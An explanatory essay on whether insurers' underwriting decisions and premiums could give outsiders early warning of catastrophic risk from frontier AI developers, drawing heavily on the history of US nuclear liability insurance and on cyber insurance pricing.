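# Insurance underwriting as an early signal of catastrophic risk from AI developers

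## How insurance works and how it could warn of harm in advance

In an insurance contract, the insurer accepts a fixed payment, the premium, and promises to pay for a specified kind of loss if it happens. Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to take on a risk, on what terms and at what price. The insurer decides before the loss happens, so it has to forecast, at least roughly, how likely the loss is and how large it would be. People who want early warning of danger have therefore taken an interest in underwriting, most recently the underwriting of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If insurers charge such a company high premiums or refuse to cover it, outsiders may be able to learn something about how dangerous its work is.

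Familiar hazards don't require this indirect method. Car crashes happen every day, and anyone with access to police reports or claims files can count them. Some losses from AI can already be counted in the same way. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) mentions fines for law firms that cited court cases an AI system had made up, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by the developer Anthropic, and a jury award of more than $240 million against Tesla over a fatal crash involving its driving software. The article also notes that many experts fear much worse, including AI helping people build biological or chemical weapons. A disaster of that kind has no precedent, so there are no victims to count or claims to study, and the people best placed to judge the danger mostly work for the companies that create it.

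Outsiders therefore look for someone who must estimate the danger in numbers beforehand and who loses money if the estimate is wrong. Insurers fit this description in principle, but the missing record hampers them too. EconoFact reports that many insurers doubt their ability to cover large AI losses for this reason. Without enough claims data, an insurer has to model how a failure could start, what else would have to go wrong, and how much damage would follow. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects insurers of AI catastrophes to work this way, as nuclear insurers do.

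### How an insurer writes a liability policy

Liability insurance pays damages that the policyholder owes to others. A company that wants it usually starts with a broker, who knows which insurers take which risks. The broker helps the company complete an application, which covers what the company sells and to whom, its revenue, its past claims and lawsuits, and the precautions it takes. The broker sends the application to several insurers. At each one, an underwriter, the employee with authority to accept or decline, reads it, asks further questions and sometimes sends an engineer or a security specialist to inspect the company.

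If the underwriter makes an offer, it sets a limit, a retention and exclusions as well as a price. The limit is the most the policy will pay. The retention is the part of a loss that the company pays before the insurer pays anything. Exclusions are clauses that remove particular kinds of loss from the policy. Few insurers want to provide a very large limit alone, so big companies buy cover in layers. Suppose a company has a retention of $5 million, a first policy with a limit of $20 million, and a second policy from another insurer that covers the next $75 million. If a court awards $60 million against the company, it pays $5 million itself, the first insurer pays $20 million and the second pays $35 million. On an award of $300 million, both insurers pay their full limits and the company pays the other $205 million, including its retention.

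Reinsurers insure insurance companies. A reinsurer may take a share of every policy of a given type or assess one large risk by itself. Either way, its views affect the customer, because an insurer whose reinsurer excludes a hazard must either bear that risk alone or exclude it too.

Most liability policies run for a year, and at renewal the insurer can change the price, add an exclusion or decline to renew. Many policies also cover only claims made during the year, whenever the underlying mistake occurred, so a worried insurer can often leave before old mistakes lead to lawsuits. Anyone looking for warnings in underwriting decisions therefore gets a new decision every year, but that decision often commits the insurer for only the next twelve months.

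In the United States the states regulate insurance, and how much an outsider can see depends on which part of the market a company uses. Insurers with a license in a state generally have to file their standard policy wording with its insurance department, which in some states must approve the wording before use. These filings leave a trail. It was through them that outsiders learned in April 2026, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recounts, that state commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

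Odd or very large risks tend to go to the "surplus lines" market, where insurers without a license in the state sell through specially licensed brokers. These insurers can generally set their own policy wording and prices without filing them with regulators. Customers have less protection, since the state funds that pay claims when a licensed insurer fails usually do not cover surplus lines policies. A company that has an unusual technology and needs high coverage limits is likely to buy at least part of its insurance in this market, where the terms stay private.

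### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Many of the questions underwriters ask and the terms they impose are meant to address two old problems. The first is moral hazard, which means that policyholders have less incentive to take care when somebody else pays for the loss. It grows with the coverage limit (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Insurers counter it by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, charging each customer according to its own risk, monitoring customers, making cover depend on particular precautions, and refusing claims from customers who broke the terms.

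Scholars disagree about how well this works. Some point to insurers that audited their customers, paid for safety research and enforced private safety codes. Others have collected cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win market share or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a specialist AI insurer, believes that insurers could reduce harm from frontier AI if lawmakers designed the market carefully, though his employer has an interest in that conclusion. Whether or not they reduce harm, the remedies for moral hazard matter here because an insurer learns about its customers largely by applying them. An insurer that never inspects its customers will know little more about them than the public does.

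Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to be the most eager to buy insurance. Suppose half the companies in a trade expect losses of $1 million a year, the other half expect $3 million, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. It has to charge about $2 million. Many of the safer companies will decide that this is too much and leave, so the average loss among the remaining customers rises towards $3 million, and the price rises with it. A safe company that stays pays a price that mainly reflects the other customers' risk. CSIS argues that insurers of businesses that use AI face both difficulties at once, because they cannot see which models their customers run, for what purposes, or whether the controls that customers describe exist.

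### When an underwriting decision counts as evidence

An event is a signal of some claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false, or the reverse. The likelihood ratio measures by how much:

likelihood ratio = probability of the event if the claim is true ÷ probability of the event if the claim is false

A ratio of one means that the event is not evidence for or against the claim. To update a belief, an observer multiplies the prior odds by the ratio.

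A refusal to insure can look alarming but is weak evidence of danger if insurers would also refuse most safe developers. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a developer's work carries a serious risk of catastrophe, and then every insurer the developer approaches declines. If insurers would turn away 90 percent of dangerous developers and 80 percent of safe ones, because the technology is too new for them to assess, a refusal is only 1.125 times as likely for a dangerous developer as for a safe one (0.9 ÷ 0.8). The outsider's estimate should rise from 10 percent to about 11. If insurers could look inside these companies and turned away 60 percent of the dangerous ones but only 10 percent of the safe ones, the ratio would be 6 and the estimate should rise to 40 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

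In the timid market of this example, an offer of cover is more informative than a refusal. Dangerous developers receive an offer 10 percent of the time and safe developers 20 percent of the time, so an offer should roughly halve the outsider's 10 percent estimate. But the insurer that makes the only offer may be the most optimistic one. When several bidders estimate the same uncertain quantity, the winner tends to be the one who erred most on the favorable side, which economists call the winner's curse. Insurers seem to be aware of this. Trout's 2024 paper cites an observation that they charge extra for uncertainty, probably to protect themselves against the curse.

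An observer also should not multiply by the ratio once for every insurer that declines, because ten insurers that depend on the same reinsurer, or copy the same standard clause, may all be following a single decision.

An underwriting decision can serve as a signal to the public only if the insurer knows something about the danger that outsiders do not, the insurer pays for its errors, and other people can see what it decided.

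An insurer's decision is a useful warning only if it adds to what people already know. During the war between the United States and Iran, insurers withdrew war-risk cover for ships in the Strait of Hormuz on March 5, 2026. They had money at stake and the whole shipping trade could see the decision, but everyone already knew that missiles and mines were dangerous. The same withdrawal a month before the first missile would have given the trade new information.

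For premiums to be a useful warning, an insurer must lose money both when it underestimates a risk and when it overestimates one. An insurer that charges too little pays claims that its premiums do not cover, and one that charges too much loses customers to a rival. But an insurer that has no rival, or does not want the business, can overestimate a danger for years and lose little money. The coverage limit also matters, because an insurer that can lose at most $50 million has little reason to study whether the harm beyond that point would be $100 million or $100 billion.

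Underwriting can warn outsiders only if they can see the insurer's decision, but a policy is a private contract. Normally only the company, its broker and the insurers know the price, the coverage limit or whether an insurer refused cover, and none of them has a duty to publish this information. Outsiders see the standard wording in state filings and whatever companies or journalists reveal.

Companies already pay other outsiders to judge them. Auditors check their accounts, and credit rating agencies grade their bonds, usually for a fee from the company that issues the bonds. A well-known weakness of this arrangement is that a judge who disappoints the client may not get the next contract. An insurer is also paid by the company it judges and may lose the customer by being too strict. But an insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay the resulting claims, whereas a rating agency that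 grades a bad bond too generously keeps its fee, though it risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit.

This gives insurers an advantage, but a limited one, because claims can take years to arrive, and an underwriter whose bonus depends on this year's premiums may have changed jobs by then. Auditors and rating agencies also have an advantage over insurers, because they write their opinions for other people to read. An insurer can decline coverage without giving reasons, or exclude risks it does not understand, and keep what it has learned to itself.

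### Nuclear liability insurance in the United States

Nuclear power is the usual precedent for insuring a technology that has no record of disasters, and both Trout and CSIS borrow from it in their AI proposals. Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954, but they hesitated. According to Multinational Monitor (1986), a vice president of Westinghouse, later the largest manufacturer of reactors, testified that his company would not build even a test reactor unless Congress protected it against public liability.

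Insurers were wary as well. In 1956 they formed a pool, an association in which each member takes a share of every policy, and offered $60 million of liability cover. No other American industry had ever had more than $15 million available to it, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021). The pool's cover still fell far short of what a serious accident might cost. Congress closed part of the gap with the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957, which capped liability for a single accident at $560 million. The insurers would pay the first $60 million and the federal government the next $500 million.

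The insurers' refusal in 1957 to go above $60 million was probably weak evidence about the safety of reactors. That figure was already four times their previous maximum, and by their own account, on which Arceneaux and colleagues draw heavily, they had no loss history to calculate from and relied on underwriting judgment. They might well have stopped near the same figure whether reactors were safe or not. Their caution still mattered, because it decided whether anyone would build. A memorandum to President Ford, *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15323* (The White House, 1974), still described the threat of liability claims without the Act as "a major, if not fatal, obstacle" to the growth of nuclear power.

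The government's share then shrank. In 1975 Congress added retrospective premiums, which the owners of all large reactors pay only if an accident at any one reactor uses up its private policy. The charge was at first no more than $5 million per reactor. When the 80th large reactor received its license in November 1982, the owners' potential payments reached $400 million. Together with $160 million of private cover, they equaled the old cap, and the federal indemnity for large reactors effectively ended. Congress later raised the charge per reactor and tied it to inflation. The Act now runs to the end of 2065.

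The pool has operated since the late 1970s as American Nuclear Insurers and has raised its limit in steps from $60 million to $500 million. The following amounts for a large power reactor come from federal regulations in the eCFR's *Title 10* as of August 2026 and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* of July 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private policy | Members of the insurers' pool and their reinsurers | $500 million per site |
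| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 participating reactors | Up to $158.026 million per reactor, and at most $24.714 million of that in one year; about $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge, if a court finds that claims may exceed both layers | The same owners | Up to 5 percent more, about $7.9 million per reactor |
| Anything beyond | Nobody in advance; Congress decides on further relief | Not fixed |

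The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total at about $16.3 billion, including the surcharge. Reactor owners paying the yearly maximum would need more than six years to pay their full share. Critics call the cap on liability a subsidy to the industry. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan at more than $200 billion and accept that damage from a rare, severe accident in the United States could exceed the available funds.

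Reactor owners have never had to pay under the retrospective layer. Three Mile Island in 1979, the country's worst nuclear power accident, cost the pool about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, when the private layer stood at $140 million. Between 1957 and the end of 2018, the pool received claims over 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million in all, including for Three Mile Island.

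The pool's decisions seem to meet the three conditions only in part. Its engineers inspect reactors regularly, so it knows more than the public does. It has money at stake, but its losses are limited. The $500 million is a ceiling for the whole life of a site, according to American Nuclear Insurers, and the pool does not carry all of it. In 2019 the members kept 66 percent of the exposure under each policy and passed 27.1 percent to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the nuclear utilities it insures, so more than a quarter of the risk went back to the industry the pool was assessing. The pool also refunds part of the premium over time when losses stay low, which makes the price harder to interpret. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million. After Fukushima one member left the pool, but the premiums did not change, and in 2017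 the pool raised its limit. The pool may have judged that American reactors were safer, or its price may respond little to news.

Apart from specialist nuclear policies, every property and liability policy in the United States excludes nuclear accidents. The wording is the same everywhere, and insurers include it because these accidents are covered separately, so a homeowner learns nothing from it about the nearest reactor.

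Nuclear insurance is unusually visible to outsiders because of legal requirements. Owners of large reactors must hold as much private liability cover as they can buy on reasonable terms, and those who meet this requirement with a policy must file proof of it with the NRC. The NRC publishes average premiums. At least 30 days before a policy ends, the owner must notify the NRC of its renewal or file other proof of protection. The NRC can suspend or revoke the license of an owner whose protection is insufficient.

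## What a premium says about the probability of loss

The NRC publishes average premiums for nuclear liability cover, so anyone can ask what chance of an accident the insurers had in mind when they set them. To find out, an outsider has to reverse the steps by which an insurer builds a price:

premium = expected payout + loadings

The expected payout is the average amount the insurer would pay in a year if the same year were repeated many times. Loadings are the amounts it adds for costs, profit, volatility and uncertainty. Outsiders see only the premium, which is the sum of the two, and have to guess how it divides. They usually rely on the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums earned. An insurer that aims for a loss ratio of 50 percent expects to pay out half of what it collects.

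Take a hypothetical developer that buys a liability policy with a limit of $300 million at a premium rate of 8 percent, meaning that the yearly premium is 8 percent of the limit. It pays $24 million a year. If the insurer aims for a loss ratio of 50 percent, its expected payout is $12 million a year. If every loss would use up the whole limit, that is a 4 percent chance, or one in 25, of a $300 million payout each year. The arithmetic shortens to:

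yearly chance of a full-limit loss = premium rate × target loss ratio

The 8 percent in this example comes from the middle of a range in Trout's 2025 article. He thinks a few large surplus lines insurers might cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars for about 6 to 10 percent of the limit. This is his impression from conversations with insurers, not a record of policies sold, and he works for an AI insurer, so it is a rough guide to what insurers would charge. He puts typical cyber insurance at 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit and gives 40 to 60 percent as the usual range for target loss ratios. Multiplying the rates by these ratios gives a yearly chance of a full-limit loss of 2.4 to 6 percent for AI and 0.02 to 0.3 percent for cyber. Nuclear liability cover for a site with one reactor cost about 0.22 percent of the limit in 2025, near the middle of the range for cyber insurance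 prices.

It takes several assumptions, most of them doubtful, to conclude from these numbers that insurers think an AI developer is dozens of times more likely than a nuclear plant to use up its policy.

### What one price leaves open

In the example, the insurer's $12 million expected payout could come from a 4 percent chance of losing the full $300 million, a 40 percent chance of a $30 million loss, or a 2 percent chance of a full-limit loss together with a 12 percent chance of a $50 million loss. The premium is $24 million in every case. If the insurer's loss ratio is known, 4 percent is still an upper bound on the chance of a full-limit loss, because a 4 percent chance of one already accounts for the whole expected payout. It is also a lower bound on the chance of any loss, because no payout can exceed the limit.

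A premium gives no information about how far a loss might exceed the policy limit. If the limit is $300 million, the insurer pays $300 million whether a court awards $300 million or $300 billion. Statisticians call this censoring, meaning that every loss above a certain size looks the same in the data. A developer with a 4 percent yearly chance of doing $300 million of damage would pay the same premium as one with a 4 percent yearly chance of doing $300 billion, although the expected harm is $12 million a year in the first case and $12 billion in the second.

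Losses just above a few hundred million dollars need not be the kind of catastrophe that worries AI experts. In July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and Trout cites estimates of insured losses between $400 million and $1.5 billion. An underwriter who expected one such outage every 25 years, and did not consider biological weapons at all, could arrive at the same 8 percent.

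An outsider can learn more from the prices of separate layers of cover. Suppose the insurer in the example charges $12 million for the first $100 million of cover and another $12 million for the next $200 million, for the same total of $24 million. With a loss ratio of 50 percent, the expected payout is 6 percent of the lower layer and 3 percent of the upper one. Those percentages are also the average chance that a loss reaches a given dollar in each layer. With prices for enough layers, an outsider could draw a curve showing how the chance of a loss falls as its size grows. The curve would stop at the top of the highest layer anyone sells, which for AI catastrophes seems to be a few hundred million dollars.

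A liability premium also depends on the courts, because the insurer pays only if somebody can show that the policyholder is legally responsible. The price therefore combines the chance of harm with the chance that the policyholder is held liable for it. Trout notes that frontier AI has virtually no relevant case law. An underwriter who thinks a disaster is likely but doubts that victims could win in court might charge the same as one who thinks a disaster is unlikely but expects victims to win.

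### Nuclear premiums before and after Three Mile Island

The first serious attempts at this kind of inference concerned nuclear power. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, testified at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant. Wood's *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* describes how he estimated the risk of an accident from the layers of the plant's liability cover. Insurers charged $32,500 for the first million dollars of cover on a typical reactor. The price of each further million fell until cover reached $40 million, and then stayed at $1,000 up to the limit at the time, $95 million. Denenberg assumed that 42 percent of the premium went on expenses, which left $580 of every $1,000 for losses. Dividing $580 by $1 million gives 0.00058, or about a 1 in 1,700 chance per reactor per year that an accident would cause damage in the top layer.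 The same method gives about 1 in 53 for the first million dollars.

Wood thought the price per million dollars of cover should have kept falling between $40 million and $95 million, because larger accidents should be rarer, but it stayed flat. The general manager of the nuclear insurance pools had said that no company would tie up its resources for less than $1,000 per million. If that was the minimum, insurers would have charged the same whether they thought the chance of loss was 1 in 1,700 or 1 in 100,000. The price is therefore better understood as setting a ceiling on their estimate, since an insurer selling at this price makes money on average only if the true chance is lower than about 1 in 1,700.

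A premium is not always an upper limit on the losses an insurer expects. An insurer may knowingly sell below cost to win customers or to collect data on a new kind of loss, and Trout expects insurers to do some of both if many AI companies have to buy modest amounts of cover.

The official estimate of the danger was much lower than Denenberg's. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as the Rasmussen report after its director, Norman Rasmussen, put the chance that a reactor core would melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. Its analysts listed the events that might start an accident, followed each through the possible failures of safety systems, and multiplied the probabilities along the way. Critics pointed out that analysts can never be sure they have listed every route to an accident, and that each missing route makes the estimate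 too low.

Three Mile Island tested the two approaches. The accident came after about 500 reactor-years of American experience (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and the insurers settled the main damage claims for $25 million. Wood calculated that the Rasmussen report put the chance of an accident that costly at about 1 in 33,000 per reactor-year, while insurers' prices implied about 1 in 1,060. The chance of such an accident within 500 reactor-years would have been only 1.5 percent at the Rasmussen rate and about 38 percent at the insurers' rate. The accident was therefore about 25 times as probable on the insurers' figure as on the government's, a large likelihood ratio for a single event. Wood concluded that the private insurers' implicit estimates were more accurate than the official ones, and that the insurers had, if anything, underestimated the risk in their prices.

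These premiums were set before the accident, so this is the cleaner of the two nuclear tests. It still rests on one accident and on a price that may have been close to the minimum.

### The 1981 estimate of 1 in 400

The better-known version of the nuclear precedent comes from a report that had a different purpose. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, were advising the NRC on whether utilities could jointly insure the cost of dismantling reactors. They needed the chance that an accident would end a reactor's working life, and they tried to extract it from the premiums of existing insurance. Their formula adds some detail to the one at the start of this section:

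probability = premium × share of losses from the largest events × (1 − expense share) ÷ (payout × other factors)

The "other factors" include profit, the interest an insurer earns on premiums before it pays claims, refunds to customers, and any right to collect more money after an accident. For the commercial pool's property insurance, which pays for damage to the reactor itself, they started from a premium of $1 million to $1.75 million a year for $300 million of cover. They took 30 percent as the expense share and assumed that three quarters of expected losses came from accidents big enough to use up the policy. Before the other factors, this gives a yearly chance between 1 in 571 and 1 in 327. They repeated the exercise for liability cover and for two mutual insurers owned by the utilities, with these results:

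| Insurance in 1981 | Yearly premium per reactor | Payout for a large accident | Implied yearly chance, after all adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial pool, liability | $273,000 to $750,000 (average $380,000) | $73 million to $93 million assumed; limit $160 million | 1 in 571 to 1 in 219 |
| Commercial pool, property | $1 million to $1.75 million | $300 million | 1 in 622 to 1 in 307 |
| Nuclear Mutual Limited, property | $1.38 million | $375 million | 1 in 2,173 to 1 in 277 |
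| Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, cost of replacement power | $1.51 million | $156 million | 1 in 757 to 1 in 64 |

The ranges for the two mutuals are very wide because a mutual can ask its members for more money after an accident. Nuclear Mutual Limited could collect up to 14 times the annual premium afterward, so it could charge almost anything beforehand. Chernick and colleagues therefore relied on the commercial pools and settled on a probability of about 1 in 400, with a range of 1 in 750 to 1 in 200.

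Their adjustment for refunds mattered less than one might expect. The commercial pool refunded unused liability premiums after ten years, but at 1980 interest rates a dollar due in ten years was worth only 34 cents, and one bad accident in the meantime could cancel the refund. Interest on the premiums had a larger effect. The pool held liability premiums for about two and a half years on average before paying a major claim, and at 11.5 percent a year, interest increased their value by 31 percent over that time.

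They did not use Denenberg's method of looking at the last million dollars of cover, because reactor owners had to buy all the liability cover that was commercially available. How the pool split the total price among the layers might therefore not have meant anything. The same objection applies to any market where customers cannot choose how much to buy.

Trout presents the 1981 result as evidence of insurers' "long-run *ex ante* accuracy". He says the premiums implied a core damage frequency of roughly 1 in 400 reactor-years, and that a 1992 NRC study of actual events showed this was closer to the truth than Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000. The original report supports a weaker claim.

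Chernick and colleagues estimated the probability of an accident that forces the owner to shut a reactor permanently and leaves more contamination than an ordinary dismantling would involve, not the probability of core damage. A reactor can suffer very expensive damage without its core melting, and the Rasmussen report assumed that such accidents were much more common than the ones it studied. The 1981 report calls the two sets of results "not strictly comparable". Its explanations for the gap are that the Rasmussen figures may be biased, that the events differ, that insurers may have had other information or opinions, or that its own formula may be wrong.

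The liability figures allow a somewhat fairer comparison, because both the pool and the Rasmussen report dealt with harm outside the plant. If every core melt used up the whole $160 million policy, a chance of 1 in 20,000 would justify a premium of about $12,700 a year. The average premium was $380,000, 30 times as much. The real gap was wider, since the Rasmussen report estimated that most core melts would cause less than $1 million of damage to other people's property.

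A more serious difficulty is that the premiums date from 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. By then anyone could estimate the risk by counting accidents. There had been one of the relevant kind in 517 reactor-years at American light-water reactors, the standard commercial design, or one in 416 if the small early plants are left out. The same accident also affected other inputs to the estimate. Chernick and colleagues estimated the largest events' share of losses, three-quarters, by comparing the $300 million property loss at Three Mile Island with all the pool's property losses. They took the bottom of their range for large liability claims from the $25 million settlement. An estimate of 1 in 400 based on these inputs adds little to the accident count and doesn't show whether insurers had anticipated the accident.

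The later record doesn't match either estimate. Since 1981, American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another accident that destroyed a reactor, as Three Mile Island did. At a constant rate of 1 in 400, there should have been ten or more. Over the industry's whole history the rate is about 1 in 5,000, which is closer to Rasmussen's figure than to the one Chernick and colleagues took from the premiums. Regulators and utilities tightened safety considerably after 1979, so the insurers may have been right about the reactors of the time. If so, premiums should have fallen as the reactors got safer.

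The average liability premium in 1981 was $380,000 for $160 million of cover, or 0.24 percent of the limit, and the rate had hardly changed by 2025, when it was 0.22 percent. The pool still refunds part of the premium to customers, which complicates the comparison, but it did so in 1981 as well. A large part of the price probably pays insurers for committing their money, as the pool manager's remark about a minimum charge suggests, and this part probably does not change much with the danger.

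The claims record before Three Mile Island could not have shown whether nuclear insurance premiums were high enough. *Price-Anderson Act*, an article in the journal *Forum* that gives the insurance industry's view, counted 60 power reactors and about 100 other nuclear facilities. Premiums ran as high as $260,000, and insurers had paid a total of $600,000 in claims. Judged by that record, the premiums would have seemed far too high, but after the accident they looked too low. When disasters are rare, an insurer that charges too little will still usually have a run of profitable years.

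### Estimating the subsidy from the liability cap

Economists have also used nuclear premiums to estimate what the Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability is worth to reactor owners. Without the cap, owners would have to pay for or insure damage above it. The expected cost of that damage is a kind of subsidy with no quoted price.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, extrapolated from the premiums that reactor owners paid for limited private cover to the cost of covering larger losses. They estimated the subsidy from the liability cap at about $60 million per reactor per year under the rules before 1982 and about $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on that paper, corrected the calculation and reduced the later figure to about $2.3 million.

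The correction changed the subsidy estimate nearly tenfold, which shows how little the premiums constrain it. The private policy covered $160 million, and after 1988 the cap stood at around $7 billion. The subsidy is the expected damage above the cap, so the estimate depends on losses more than 40 times as large as any the insurers had priced. An analyst has to assume how quickly the probability of an accident falls as its size grows, and a small change in that assumption greatly changes the estimated probability of the largest accidents. Extrapolating from a $300 million AI policy to a $300 billion disaster would mean estimating the probability of a loss 1,000 times as large as the policy covers.

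### Many prices for cyber insurance

Cyber insurance offers more evidence because insurers licensed by American states file price tables with regulators. These tables show how the premium changes with the limit, the retention and the type and size of customer. Woods, Moore and Simpson, in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (2019), collected 6,828 prices from the filings of 26 insurers. They assumed that each premium was the expected payout plus a proportional loading. They then used a computer to search for the loss distribution (the chance of each size of loss) that best reproduced each insurer's prices, and combined the results. The title refers to a county fair where the average of many guesses came very close to the true weight of an ox.

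For a hypothetical retailer with $50 million in yearly revenue, the combined distribution gave an expected liability loss of $428,000 a year and a 2.3 percent yearly chance of a loss between $100,000 and $10 million. Even if every loss in that band reached $10 million, the band would add only $230,000 to the expected loss. Losses below $100,000 could add at most about $98,000 more. At least $100,000 of the expected loss must therefore come from events above $10 million, a fifth of the company's yearly revenue. The choice of mathematical curve matters most for losses of that size.

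The method improves on using a single premium because it draws on many layers and many insurers, and it can give useful estimates of moderate losses in a field where companies keep quiet about breaches. Averaging helps only if the insurers set their prices independently. If several copied one competitor's price table, the 26 insurers might represent far fewer opinions. The estimates also depend on an assumed loading, and a high loading on a small risk can produce the same price as a low loading on a larger one.

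No comparable set of prices exists for AI catastrophes. Trout's range of 6 to 10 percent covers one size of policy and comes from private conversations.

### The charge for not knowing

All these calculations need a figure for the loadings, and for a new technology the most uncertain loading is the one for uncertainty itself. Economists call a risk ambiguous when nobody can state its probability with confidence. To measure how ambiguity affects premiums, Kunreuther, Meszaros and colleagues (1995), in *Ambiguity and Underwriter Decision Processes*, sent a questionnaire to 896 underwriters at 190 insurance companies. It asked what premium they would charge in a few invented cases, including earthquake damage to a factory and a leak from an underground storage tank. In some versions, the probability and size of the loss were both well established. In others, experts disagreed about the probability,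 the size of the loss was uncertain, or both.

When both were uncertain, the underwriters asked on average for 43 to 77 percent more than when both were known, depending on the case. Only 171 people replied, and the questions were hypothetical, but the result gives a rough estimate of the ambiguity loading underwriters apply.

Chernick and colleagues assumed that insurers added no such loading for ambiguity, arguing that a complete loss at one plant would have cost the pool's American members about $230 million after reinsurance, roughly 4 percent of their yearly profits, and that annual reports for 1979 barely mentioned Three Mile Island. Applying the questionnaire's loading to their result would lower the implied chance from 1 in 400 to between 1 in 570 and 1 in 710. To lower it to the Rasmussen report's 1 in 20,000, insurers would have had to charge 50 times the expected loss and expenses.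 An ambiguity loading could not plausibly explain that whole gap, so the difference in the events covered, the accident itself or a minimum price must account for much of it.

The same loading would lower the 4 percent in the AI example to between 2.3 and 2.8 percent. The loading could well be larger for AI, because the underwriters in the questionnaire were pricing familiar hazards, such as earthquakes and leaking tanks, while insurers of frontier developers have to price kinds of accident that have never happened.

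Capital is another cost that an outsider can easily mistake for a higher chance of loss. An insurer must be able to pay the full limit, and the investors who put up that money want a return on it. If a policy is small compared with the insurer's other business, the same money can back many policies at a low cost each, but the cost is high if the insurer has to set aside most of the $300 million for one AI developer. Suppose investors want 5 percent a year for putting the whole $300 million at risk, on top of what it earns in safe assets. That return takes $15 million of the $24 million premium, and expenses take another $4 million. Only $5 million is left for expected claims, so the implied yearly chance of a full-limit loss falls from 4 percent to 1.7 percent. The $18 million premium at the bottom of Trout's range would not cover these two costs, so an insurer charging it would need cheaper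 capital or lower expenses than the example assumes.

Premiums can rise because insurers are short of capital, even when the probability of loss has not changed. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers a large part of their reserves, and Trout reports that the price O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid per dollar of cover then rose more than 275-fold. Part of the increase corrected an earlier mistake, since insurers had included terrorism in ordinary policies without charging for it. Another part reflected the shortage of capital. Someone who knew only the two prices could not tell how much each cause contributed, and could wrongly conclude that insurers thought the airport was 275 times as dangerous as a year before.

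## Whether premiums tell a careful company from a careless one

Shortages of capital, minimum prices and charges for uncertainty affect most of an insurer's customers at once, so comparing what two companies pay at the same time removes much of what makes a single price hard to interpret. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example charges one developer $24 million a year for $300 million of cover and a rival $36 million for the same policy. If expenses and the investors' return take $19 million of each premium, the insurer expects to pay out $5 million a year for the first developer and $17 million for the rival, more than three times as much. If expenses and the return instead rise in proportion to the expected payout, the rival's expected payout is only half as large again. In both cases the insurer considers the rival the worse risk, but an outsider can't tell from the premiums exactly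 how much worse.

The comparison helps only if the insurer can tell the two companies apart, and an insurer can price a whole industry correctly without doing so. Suppose nine of ten developers each have a 1 percent yearly chance of a full-limit loss, and the tenth, which skips its safety tests, has an 11 percent chance. The average is 2 percent, so an insurer aiming for a loss ratio of 50 percent could charge all ten companies 4 percent of the limit. It would collect the right amount overall, but the careless company would pay the same premium as the others.

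Both Wood's comparison of insurers with the Rasmussen report and the 1981 estimate of 1 in 400 concerned reactors in general. An outsider can learn about one developer's conduct from insurers only if they rank the companies within an industry.

Insurers have a reason to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, because an insurer that could identify the nine careful developers could win them from its competitors with a lower price. Whether insurers succeed depends on what they can find out about their customers.

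### Inspections of nuclear plants

American Nuclear Insurers, the liability pool for reactors, knows its customers about as well as any insurer does. Its engineers inspect each plant and set an Engineering Rating Factor, which adjusts the plant's premium for how safely the owner runs it. In his 2022 dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety*, John Gudgel found that the factor correlates with regulators' reports on the plants and with a safety index that the industry keeps private.

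Both correlations suggest that the engineers can rank plants. The correlation with the private index is more useful to the public, because outsiders who saw the factor would learn something about a score that the industry does not publish. Where the factor agrees with regulators' published reports, they would learn little that they couldn't already read. Nobody can check the factor against severe accidents, since no American reactor has had one since Three Mile Island.

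The utilities' own mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also relies on inspections. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island, inspects plants, gives operators report cards and works mainly through peer pressure. Only its members can buy a policy from the insurer, and Trout reports that its inspections influence what they pay. The institute has also used stronger methods than price. By Trout's account, it once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by passing damaging information to the NRC.

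Most of the money that would pay for a nuclear accident would come from retrospective premiums, which do not depend on anyone's inspection record. These premiums have the same ceiling for every reactor, so after an accident a careful owner could owe as much as a careless one. The NRC publishes only average premiums, which hide the differences the rating factor creates.

Skeptics point out that the pool already insured Three Mile Island when the accident happened. Trout concedes that they have a point but adds that it is hard to know how many accidents there would have been without the pool. He thinks the episode suggests that mutuals monitor plants better than insurers owned by outside shareholders do, because one operator's accident damages the reputation of every plant owner. A single accident is weak evidence for that, and the utilities founded their mutual when regulators were also becoming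 much stricter.

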